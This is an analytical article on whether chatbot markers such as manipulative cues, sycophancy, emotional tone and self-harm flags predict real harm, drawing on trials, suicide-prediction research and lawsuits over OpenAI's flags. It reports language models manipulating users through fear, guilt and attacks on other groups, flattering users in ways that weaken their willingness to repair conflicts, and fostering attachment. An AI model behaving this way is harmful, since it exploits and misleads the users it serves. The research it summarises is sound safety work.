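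The null result is limited evidence against markers. It makes it unlikely that a moderate change in a chatbot's emotional tone has a large average effect within a month, but smaller effects are still possible. The text, neutral voice and engaging voice groups had about 327 people each, so a comparison of two groups would usually miss an effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, though adjusting for starting scores would help somewhat. More than 60% of recruits didn't finish, and the trial had no group without a chatbot.

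### What OpenAI's classifiers picked up

The classifiers are 25 prompts for a language model. Five are used to check a conversation for a broad theme, such as loneliness or possible dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 are used to check for specific cues, such as the chatbot using a pet name or the user seeking support, and run only if a related broad theme is present. OpenAI checked each prompt against a small set of internal examples.

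People who were lonelier when the trial began, or who had less social contact, showed more emotional cues in their conversations. Phang and colleagues saw no similar pattern for people who scored high on emotional dependence or problematic use, even though two of the five broad classifiers are meant to detect these. The "initial" scores for these two outcomes come from the end of the first week, after people had begun chatting, which should have made a link easier to find.

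Heavy users also set off the classifiers more often and reported more dependence by the end. Longer conversations may explain some of the extra flags, because one flagged message is enough to flag a whole conversation.

These results suggest that the classifiers are somewhat useful for describing who is using a chatbot. A rise in emotional cues might mean that more lonely people had started using it. But the rise would be weak evidence that dependence had increased, and the trial gives no evidence that a version of the chatbot with fewer cues would leave people less lonely.

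### DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Google DeepMind has run the most direct test of whether a marker and an outcome change together. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they supported a policy or which of two food supplements they preferred. They then learned more in one of three ways. A control group turned over cards with arguments that favoured one side. A second group chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to persuade them of one side without inventing misinformation or deceiving them. A third group chatted with the same model, which was instructed to use specific manipulative tactics. Each chat lasted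 at least five exchanges.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced two choices they believed were real. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of about three dollars to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and stake a bonus on their chosen investment. In the health studies, they could ask to see an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

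The marker was the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and maligning other groups. An LLM judge scored replies only in the policy studies, because the team hadn't validated it on other subjects. Cues appeared in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal and in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate. If each person received five replies and the cues were distributed at random, about 37% of people in the first group and 84% in the second would have seen at least one.

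The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. An opinion counts as "strengthened" if it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale that the person already leaned towards, and as "switched" if it crossed the middle to the side being promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal | Model told to manipulate | Significant difference between the two models? |
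|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: opinion switched | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: opinion strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: opinion switched | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
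| Health: opinion strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: opinion switched | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

In the policy studies, the marker more than tripled, but no outcome clearly changed. A developer who compared the two versions by their cues would have expected a larger difference in outcomes than the studies found. The share of people who switched sides was 14 points higher among those who talked to a model with a goal than among those who read cards, and telling the model to manipulate added only about 3 more points. Most of the model's influence must therefore have come from something the judge wasn't counting. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which political persuasion depended mainly on how many facts the model supplied.

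The lack of a significant difference doesn't rule out a real one, though. For switching sides on policy, the 95% interval around the gap between the two models runs from about −3 to +9 points. The model told to manipulate also did at least slightly better on all twelve outcomes before rounding, which would be surprising if the instruction had no effect. This is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the same people appear in several rows. The instruction probably had a small effect on policy opinions, far smaller than one would expect from the rise in cues.

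The three significant differences are all in finance and health, where nobody scored the cues. Manipulation may work better on those subjects, or the instruction to manipulate may have raised cues more there. The instruction may instead have changed something else. In the health studies, participants rated the model told to manipulate as more helpful and clearly more knowledgeable (3.3 against 2.8 out of 5) than the other model. In the policy studies, the two models got almost the same ratings. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safeguards on health made it stiff and repetitive. If the instruction made it less so, people may have been responding to a better conversation.

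### Fear, guilt and blame

Akbulut and colleagues also found that participants were *less* likely to move towards the model's position if their conversations contained appeals to fear or guilt. Participants were more likely to move towards it if their conversations contained statements that maligned other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news media.

Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, or the model may have used them when someone was already resisting. The researchers randomized the instructions but not the individual cues, so these correlations are as open to other explanations as those in the studies of ordinary users. They also didn't correct for the number of combinations they tested, and they revised this part of the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

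If the pattern is real, the cues should not have been added together, because a new version that swapped appeals to fear for attacks on other groups would persuade more people without changing the overall rate. Scoring each tactic separately would avoid this, but the judge may not be accurate enough. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but on a set chosen to be difficult it matched ordinary raters only 57% of the time. The experts who reviewed a few of those difficult cases agreed only weakly with the judge and not at all with the ordinary raters.

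Akbulut and colleagues point out that developers can measure a model's behaviour before release, but not its effect on the public. If manipulative behaviour reliably predicted changes in belief, developers could estimate a model's likely impact by counting manipulative cues. The researchers conclude that the link isn't reliable enough, and that developers should measure behaviour and effects separately. They would still count the cues even if they didn't predict effects, because they regard an attempt to bypass someone's reasoning as wrong in itself, whether or not it succeeds.

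The experiments were limited to one model, to people who stood to lose a few dollars, and to outcomes measured within the same session. A frightening message might affect someone with a real diagnosis differently. Indian participants' results also differed significantly from those of British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their opinions but more likely to act on them, so a marker that predicted belief in one country might not predict action in another.

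### Telling people they are right

Experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, have given markers better support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people do. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to test the effects of such endorsement.

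In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half got a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and half got one that didn't. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people read a reply to an invented conflict, and the effects were larger. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after sycophantic advice, compared with 75% after non-sycophantic advice.

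In these experiments, changing the marker also changed the outcome. But they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one that disapproved of what users had done, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. The experiments therefore can't show how much of the gap came from praise making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. In the invented conflicts, online voters had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Nobody could make that judgement about the real conflicts, and some of the people who felt more in the right probably were in the right.

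Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, dealt with the first problem by building a neutral chatbot, using a second language model to remove any remaining validation from its replies. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Participants answered different questions from those in Cheng and colleagues' study, so the results don't contradict the earlier ones, but they do suggest that criticism accounted for a good part of the earlier effect.

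Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study, in which they assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support might do some damage. The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one, with effects in standard deviations. The first four outcomes listed were the study's main ones.

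| Outcome after three weeks | Effect of sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Preference for the chatbot over friends and family as a source of advice | 0.19, significant |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08, not significant |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01, not significant |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06, not significant |
| Satisfaction with social life | −0.20, significant |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03, not significant |

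The result that looks most like harm is the fall in social satisfaction, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The researchers planned to measure it but classed it as exploratory, and it was one of many outcomes, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The evidence for a shift towards asking the chatbot for advice is stronger, though participants still slightly favoured friends and family, and whether the shift is harmful depends on the advice.

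People also liked replies that agreed with them. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Anthropic's thumbs-up data had shown the same tendency, but the users and topics in that data differed between conversations. Random assignment shows that agreement itself raises the ratings.

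### Turning up the warmth

The experiments described so far compare two or three versions, so they can't show whether the outcome rises steadily with the marker. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested five levels of how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user, for instance by joking, claiming feelings or talking about its own life. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in the internal activity of the model Llama 3.1 70B that corresponds to this behaviour. Adding the pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model more distant. The settings ran from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

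In a preliminary study of 297 people, each step up made the chatbot seem more relationship-seeking by about the same amount. The main trial assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five levels for four weeks of short weekday conversations.

People on the warm settings scored 6 points higher out of 100 on sadness when each week's conversations ended than people on the distant settings, and 10 points higher on feeling understood. They also relied on the chatbot slightly more and disclosed slightly more to it. People at first rated the warm settings 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but the gap was only 4 points by the twentieth session, while sadness at parting grew over the month.

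Attachment peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking and was lower at the highest level, where people seem to have found the chatbot excessively warm. Whether relationship-seeking works as a surrogate for attachment therefore depends on where a model starts. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about +0.28 on their scale, probably on the rising part of the curve, so making such a model less warm should reduce attachment. But making an extremely warm companion app somewhat less warm could improve its score on the marker while leaving its users more attached.

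Attachment to a chatbot is also at most an intermediate step towards harm, and it may not lead to harm at all. Kirk and colleagues found that four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for people's psychological and social health, but this doesn't show that it harmed them.

### Which results favour the markers?

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Study | Marker that the researchers moved | Outcomes that followed | Outcomes that didn't clearly follow | Last measurement |
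|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, policy studies | Manipulative cues | None | Opinions, petitions, donations | Same session |
| Phang and colleagues | Emotional cues | None | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | 4 weeks |
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsement of the user's actions | Feeling in the right, willingness to repair a conflict | None of the main ones | Same session |
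| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Agreement with the user | None | Blame, taking the other person's perspective | Same session |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated conversations | Agreement with the user | Preference for AI advice, social satisfaction | Humility, self-image, feeling understood by people, time with others | 3 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking | Attachment, but not in a straight line | No benefit to psychological and social health | 4 weeks |

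The evidence that outcomes follow the marker is strongest for endorsement. In all three of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people came away more certain they were right when a chatbot told them so than when it criticised them. Relationship-seeking comes next, subject to the caveat about its curved relationship with outcomes. The evidence is weakest for manipulative cues and emotional tone, where large or visible changes left the measured outcomes roughly the same.

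The outcomes that changed mostly concern the dispute the person had just discussed, or the chatbot itself. Outcomes further from the conversation, such as loneliness and time spent with friends, hardly changed, with social satisfaction the main exception. One explanation is that the effects are real but weaken with distance from the conversation, because so much else influences a person's social life. A less favourable explanation is that people who have just been told they were right tend to repeat it in a questionnaire straight afterwards, but would change their minds within days. A second questionnaire a month after the last chat would help to decide between these explanations, but none of the outcomes in the table comes from one.

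Even the favourable results don't show that reducing the marker by some other method would help. Cheng and colleagues noticed that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict. If that omission is why people are unwilling to apologise, a new version that stopped endorsing users but still left out the other person would improve the marker without making people more willing to apologise. Researchers also can't combine these experiments to estimate trial-level surrogacy, because each one changed a different marker and measured different outcomes.

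The experiments provide the least evidence about the harms that worry people most, such as delusions and suicide, because researchers recruited ordinary adults and, for good ethical reasons, avoided those harms. An average over ordinary adults can also hide a serious effect on a few of them. Phang and colleagues found that most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode almost never set off most of the classifiers, but a small number set some of them off in more than half of their conversations. If an agreeable chatbot made 2% of its users lonelier by a full standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 39,000 people on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. If researchers could identify the 2% in advance, they would need only 16 people on each version.

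## Can a flag pick out the person who will come to harm?

If researchers knew in advance which users an agreeable chatbot would harm, they could run far smaller trials. A company that acts on one user's flag is trying to make the same kind of prediction. The prediction has to be right about that user, but the marker doesn't have to cause the harm. A cough can be a good warning of pneumonia even though cough syrup doesn't cure it, and a marker that is useless for comparing model versions can likewise be a good warning about a person.

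Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users have a serious event in a given year, such as a suicide attempt that puts them in hospital. A system flags 50,000 users, including half of those 1,000.

| | Users | Users who have the event | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Unflagged | 9,950,000 | 500 | 0.005% |

This is a very good detector. Flagged users are 200 times as likely as unflagged users to have the event, and the specificity is 99.5%. But 99 of every 100 flagged users do not have the event, and half of the events happen to people the system didn't flag.

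The positive predictive value can't exceed the number of events divided by the number of flags. With 50,000 flags, it would be only 2% even if the system caught all 1,000 events. To catch 500 events with half its flags correct, the system could flag only 1,000 people, so it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 20,000 of the users who have no event. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.99% of users.

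These errors are separate from a detector's mistakes in classifying the text. A flag can correctly identify a user who wrote about wanting to die and still incorrectly predict what that user will do.

### What suicide research has found

Decades of research on predicting suicide are the best available guide to what chat flags might achieve. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, 5,811 of whom died by suicide, and treated suicidal thoughts as if they were a medical test for later suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of statistical models, most of which made predictions from health records.

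| Predictor of suicide | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed suicidal thoughts, psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Expressed suicidal thoughts, other people | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |
| Machine-learning models, in the populations studied | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Models of similar accuracy, in the general population | 45% | 95% | about 0.1% |

The predictive values for suicidal thoughts come from studies that followed people for an average of nine years, while the models' predictive values assume one year. Outside psychiatric care, nearly 80% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Results also varied widely around the averages, with sensitivity ranging from 0 to 97% across McHugh and colleagues' studies.

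The last two rows of the table differ only in how common suicide is. Spittal and colleagues used a rate of 0.7% a year for the populations studied and 0.01% for the general population. The effect of the rate is easiest to see in odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (share of cases flagged / share of non-cases flagged)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the chatbot example it is 50% / 0.495%, or about 101, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into odds of about 1 to 99. The suicide models had a ratio of only about 10, so the example assumes a generous level of accuracy for chat flags. A model as accurate as the suicide models, applied to the same 10 million chatbot users, would flag about 500,000 people to catch 450 events.

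A model can rank people well by risk and still have a low predictive value, meaning that few of the people it flags come to harm. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for suicide deaths after mental-health appointments. The 5% of visits with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of the deaths, but only 0.26% of the patients with those scores died by suicide within 90 days. About 5.4% attempted suicide, roughly 20 times the share who died. SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians, reports that most of the earlier models reviewed in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) had a predictive value below 1% for suicide deaths.

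Some published predictive values are much higher, partly because they are for more common outcomes. *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, a review of 104 studies, gives an average of 41%, but it covers suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are much more common than deaths. The word counts in Sehgal and colleagues' chat histories reached 34% for depression, which a quarter of their participants had.

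Study design can also inflate the share of flags that are correct. Researchers often compare a group of people who harmed themselves with a similar number who didn't, so nearly half the people in the sample have harmed themselves. In one such study of 600 children in emergency departments, which Spittal and colleagues list under Edgcomb (2023), 90% of flags were correct. In the studies that followed whole populations, the average rate of self-harm was 2.1%. At that rate, about 18% of the same model's flags would have been correct. A chat study that compared 100 users who had been in hospital with 100 who hadn't would have the same flaw.

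Chat logs have one advantage over this research because they may record suicidal thoughts as they return. Such thoughts can come and go within a short time, and most of the studies asked about them once and then waited years. McHugh and colleagues leave open whether measurements closer to the event would predict better. They also found that suicide plans were more strongly associated with suicide than unspecified suicidal thoughts were (odds ratios of 8.5 and 3.2), although only four studies looked at plans. A marker for recent, specific planning is therefore a better candidate than one for any mention of suicide.

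But fewer events happen in a short period, which lowers the predictive value again. In an example from Spittal and colleagues, 6.5% of patients discharged from a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year, and 2.1% do so within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the models achieved, 58% of flagged patients would harm themselves within the year and 30% within the four weeks.

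Human review may help less than hoped. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, clinicians' assessments had an AUROC of 0.67 for attempts within one month and 0.60 for attempts within six months. Suppose a company's reviewers matched the clinicians' one-month accuracy, and the company kept only the cases they rated highest, using a cutoff that dismissed 90% of the false flags. If the ratings followed bell curves, the company would keep only about 127 of the 500 real cases, and the predictive value would rise from 1% to 2.5%. Reviewers with months of chat history might do better, but a company should measure that before relying on it.

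### Suicidal thoughts as a surrogate for suicide

Suicidal thoughts are also an obvious surrogate for suicide in treatment trials, because most trials have too few suicides to show whether a treatment prevents them. But a treatment can affect suicidal thoughts and suicide very differently.

One reason is that so many deaths occur among people who haven't expressed suicidal thoughts. If a treatment halved the number of people outside psychiatric care who express them, and lowered the risk of each person it helped to that of people who don't express them, it would prevent only about 9% of suicides, by McHugh and colleagues' figures. The studies recorded thoughts only at the start, so a treatment that also prevented thoughts from arising later could prevent more. Even so, a 50% fall in suicidal thoughts doesn't imply that deaths fell by as much.

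A treatment can also prevent deaths without reducing suicidal thoughts. If a family locks away a relative's medication, the relative may think about suicide as often as before but be less able to act on a sudden impulse. A trial that measured only thoughts would miss this benefit. Conversely, a treatment could relieve mild, passing thoughts in many people but do nothing for the few who are close to an attempt, so that suicidal thoughts fall sharply while deaths barely change.

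Chatbot users also don't type every thought they have, so an update could lower the marker just by making them less willing to mention suicide.

### Two cases in which OpenAI's systems had flagged a user

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, but the company never stopped a conversation. They also allege that a photograph Adam sent early on the morning he died, showing what he meant to use, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

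OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. Both sides accept that he discussed suicide with the chatbot, but they disagree about whether OpenAI should have done more and whether that would have saved him. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families in San Francisco who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

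The two accounts of the warnings are compatible, because OpenAI's system may have flagged hundreds of messages while the chatbot repeatedly told Adam to seek help. If so, he died despite receiving this gentle response many times. A confidence score of 90% means the system is 90% sure that a message contains self-harm content, not that the user has a 90% chance of dying. The alleged score for the photograph shows the weakness of judging each item alone, since the earlier conversations would have made the photograph's meaning clear.

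In the other case, the victims had nothing to do with the chats. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot her mother and stepbrother, then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI's safety team had flagged her conversations about gun violence in June 2025, but the company did not alert the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting.

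British Columbia's lawsuit goes further, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. This allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The lawsuit also claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

That may be true, but the flag alone can't establish it. The attack came about eight months after the flag, and a call's effect would have depended on what the police could lawfully do in June and whether that would still have mattered in February. The chats might show how specific the threat was, but the province's attorney general says OpenAI refused to share them with the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised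 the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, has since reported on the chatbot's replies, including "You can still be twisted." Such replies bear on whether the chatbot made an attack more likely, which is a separate question from whether the flag predicted one.

### Why these cases can't give a predictive value

To calculate a flag's predictive value, we need to know how many people received it, and the news reports on these cases don't include that number. If OpenAI's staff had flagged 20 users for similar conversations about gun violence that June, one attack among them would mean a predictive value of 5%, which is high enough to be alarming. With 20,000 flagged users, it would be 0.005%.

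We can't estimate the flags' sensitivity from the cases either, because people sue a chatbot company over a death when the logs contain something disturbing. If an attacker used ChatGPT only for homework, nobody would count the attack as one the flags missed.

Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer. Adam's parents argue that an analysis of all his conversations would have revealed "textbook warning signs", including isolation and explicit planning. They might well be right, but to find out how well those signs predict harm, someone would have to look for them in the accounts of living users too, without knowing which users had died.

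The allegation about OpenAI's staff matters more than the flag itself. If several trained people read the Tumbler Ridge conversations and wanted to call the police, they had presumably judged this user more dangerous than most of those flagged. But we can't tell how good that judgement was without knowing how often the staff recommended calling the police and what happened in the other cases.

### When is a 1% risk enough to act?

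A flag with a low predictive value can still be useful. People install smoke alarms even though burnt toast sets off nearly every alarm, because checking the kitchen takes a minute and a fire can kill them. Whether a flag is good enough depends on what the company does with it.

If the company responds to a user whose risk is p, it has a 1 − p chance of bothering someone who would have been fine. If it does nothing, it has a p chance of missing a real case. The two expected costs are equal when:

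p = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The company should respond when the risk is high enough to justify the false alarms. How serious a miss is depends on how much harm responding would have averted, and so on how well the response works. At a risk of 1%, responding is worthwhile if a miss is more than 99 times as serious as a false alarm.

The table applies the rule to the 50,000 flagged users. All its inputs are invented. One unwanted message counts as one unit of harm, and a serious event counts as 100,000.

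| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Share of events prevented | Cost of a miss | Risk needed to justify it | Events prevented among flagged users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message offering a crisis line | 1 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| A call from a trained counsellor | 50 | 5% | 5,000 | 1% | 25 |
| A visit from the police | 2,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 9% | 100 |

With a 1% predictive value, the message is clearly worthwhile and the call roughly breaks even. The police visit prevents the most events but falls far short of breaking even, because the police would also visit 49,500 people who would not have had an event. Such visits can end in an arrest, a forced admission or violence. If one in 500 of the unneeded visits led to a serious event, the resulting 99 events would cancel almost all of the benefit.

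The 1% is also an average. Some flagged users will have a 5% risk and others 0.2%, and the rule applies to each person's own risk. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each response, low for messages and much higher for involving the police. A user who names a target, a weapon and a date may well exceed the highest threshold, even though the typical flagged user is far below it. If the table had assumed that an event would kill several people, the risk needed for a police visit would be lower, but attacks like the one at Tumbler Ridge are also far rarer than suicides.

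Medical research gives some support for acting on weak predictions. Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation in which contacting and following up patients could be cost-effective if the test had a specificity of 95% and caught at least 17% of cases. Cognitive behavioural therapy, which is much more expensive, needed a test that caught at least 36%. The pooled models catch about 45%, so they would meet both thresholds.

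Spittal and colleagues nonetheless oppose using the models to decide who gets help, because more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die would be classed as low risk and might not get it. They would instead give every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm a proper assessment and follow-up care. That makes sense for a group in which about 16% harm themselves again within a year. It would not work for 10 million chatbot users, because no company could arrange a counsellor's call for each of them. A company can, however, make the chatbot's ordinary replies safe for everyone and use flags only to decide who gets the help it has to ration.

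A gentle response may also be right for people who were never going to attempt suicide. McHugh and colleagues argue that clinicians should ask about suicidal thoughts because patients who express them are in distress, even though the thoughts predict suicide poorly. Someone who tells a chatbot they want to die would benefit from a kind reply and a crisis line number whether their risk of dying that year is 1% or 0.01%. Counting the flag as a false alarm in such cases understates its value.

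### When the response works

Preventing harm among flagged users makes the flag look less accurate. Suppose a company finds a way to prevent 60% of the 500 events among its flagged users. Only 200 now happen, so the observed predictive value falls from 1% to 0.4%. The observed sensitivity also falls, from 50% to 29%, because flagged users account for 200 of the remaining 700 events. A manager who saw only these figures might shut the system down even though it was helping to prevent 300 events.

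The suicide studies probably have a mild form of this problem, since clinicians treat the patients who worry them and some of that treatment presumably works. This is unlikely to change the conclusion much, because even if treatment had prevented half the deaths among the patients with the highest risk scores, their risk without it would have been only about 0.5% over 90 days.

A company also cannot count every flagged user who comes to no harm as a success, because 99 out of 100 would have come to no harm anyway. To tell the people it helped from those who never needed help, the company has to know what happens to similar flagged users who get a different response.

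## What studies would link chat markers to later harm?

The right study for testing whether a marker is linked to harm depends on whether the marker is meant to warn about a person, track a population or compare versions of a model. If a company randomly assigned flagged users to get either a call from a counsellor or only a crisis-line message, then compared what happened to the two groups, it would be testing the call rather than the marker's link to harm. All these studies are difficult in practice because AI developers hold the chats, while hospitals, families and the users themselves know the outcomes.

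### An outcome common enough to count

The choice of outcome largely determines how big a study has to be. Suppose researchers compare two versions of a chatbot, with equal numbers of users on each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level (80% power), they need about this many users per version:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of users who come to harm on each version, and 7.85 follows from the chosen power and significance level. The table uses invented rates to apply the formula to a new version that prevents a tenth of the harm.

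| Outcome | Old version | New version | Users per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false belief that lasts a month | 5% | 4.5% | 28,000 |
| Losing a job | 1.0% | 0.9% | 148,000 |
| A psychiatric admission | 1.0 per 10,000 | 0.9 per 10,000 | 15 million |

Bigger effects are much easier to detect. A study of a version that halved admissions would need about 470,000 users in each group. But few updates are likely to have an effect that large, since chatbots probably play no part in most admissions.

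For the same reason, a small study that finds no serious harm is weak evidence of safety. If one user in 10,000 had a psychotic episode, a study of 1,284 users would have an 88% chance of including no cases. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on an AI model's safety test likewise means less the rarer the harm is.

Intermediate outcomes, such as lasting false beliefs or lost work, are therefore probably the most practical ones to measure. But they are still surrogates if the real aim is to prevent psychiatric admissions. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by choosing outcomes that are bad in themselves. For example, someone who loses a job because they stayed at home to watch a neighbour has been harmed even if they never see a psychiatrist.

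Payslips can confirm that someone lost work, but a false belief is harder to establish. A person who believes their neighbour is spying on them, for example, may be right. Interviewers could ask how certain the person is, what would change their mind and what a relative thinks, and two assessors could then judge the answers independently.

### Following people who donate their chats

In a cohort study, researchers recruit users before any harm has occurred, measure their health and beliefs, and ask them to donate their chat histories. They repeat the survey and collect new chats every few months. They can then check whether people whose chats carried the marker in spring are worse off by summer than people who started out equally well but whose chats lacked it. This shows whether the marker came before the decline and how well it predicts fairly common outcomes. It can't rule out that something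 else, such as a divorce, caused both the marker and the decline.

Hwang, Li and colleagues came close to this design in *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). They surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them talk to a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks and fill in a questionnaire after each chat. By the final week, 84 were taking part. This gave the team transcripts and repeated measurements from the same people, but the outcomes measured were attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it, not health or work. A study of 84 people can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.3 or more.

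In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the 386 transcripts from those weekly chats for users' vulnerability and the chatbot's responses. They used participants' depression, anxiety and loneliness scores to sort people into risk groups, not as later outcomes. The labels varied in accuracy, and the model found only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere.

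The other partial example is *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Three of the four researchers are affiliated with Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. Users answered single questions in the app at the start and after four weeks. Sleep, life satisfaction and relationships improved slightly. Agreement with the statement "I have special abilities that others do not", a measure of grandiosity, averaged 2.19 out of 4 at the start and 2.18 at the end.

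A steady average can hide a few people who became grandiose. The study also had no comparison group, and people may start using such an app at a low point from which many would recover anyway. It included only people who answered at week four, so it left out those who gave up on the app or were too ill to reply. Half of those included had used the app on at least 19 of the 28 days. The researchers measured use from the conversation logs, but they compared outcomes only with the amount of use, such as days and minutes, and not with the content of the conversations. Adding a marker to that analysis would improve it with little extra work.

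Donor cohorts also shrink quickly. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) describes an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 people finished and donated their ChatGPT histories. When researchers invited those 767 back, they obtained linked histories for 425, about 15% of the original group. A marker that flags 1% of people would flag about four of those 425. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 of 1,131 Character.AI users contributed chats. People with the most troubling chats may be the least willing to share them, and researchers can't check this from the donated chats alone.

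### Linking chats to medical records

In a linkage study, participants donate their chats and let researchers look up their diagnoses, prescriptions and admissions, or their entries in a national register. Researchers can keep following people through these records after they stop answering surveys. Records from before the chats also show whether someone was already ill, which researchers mostly couldn't determine in the studies of ordinary use. The main weakness is that much of the harm never appears in these records.

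Researchers also have to recruit from groups in which the harm is more common. If an admission affects one person in 10,000 a year, 10,000 ordinary donors would have about one admission among them in a year. Among 1,000 people leaving a psychiatric hospital, about 65 would harm themselves within a year, at the rate Spittal and colleagues use in their example.

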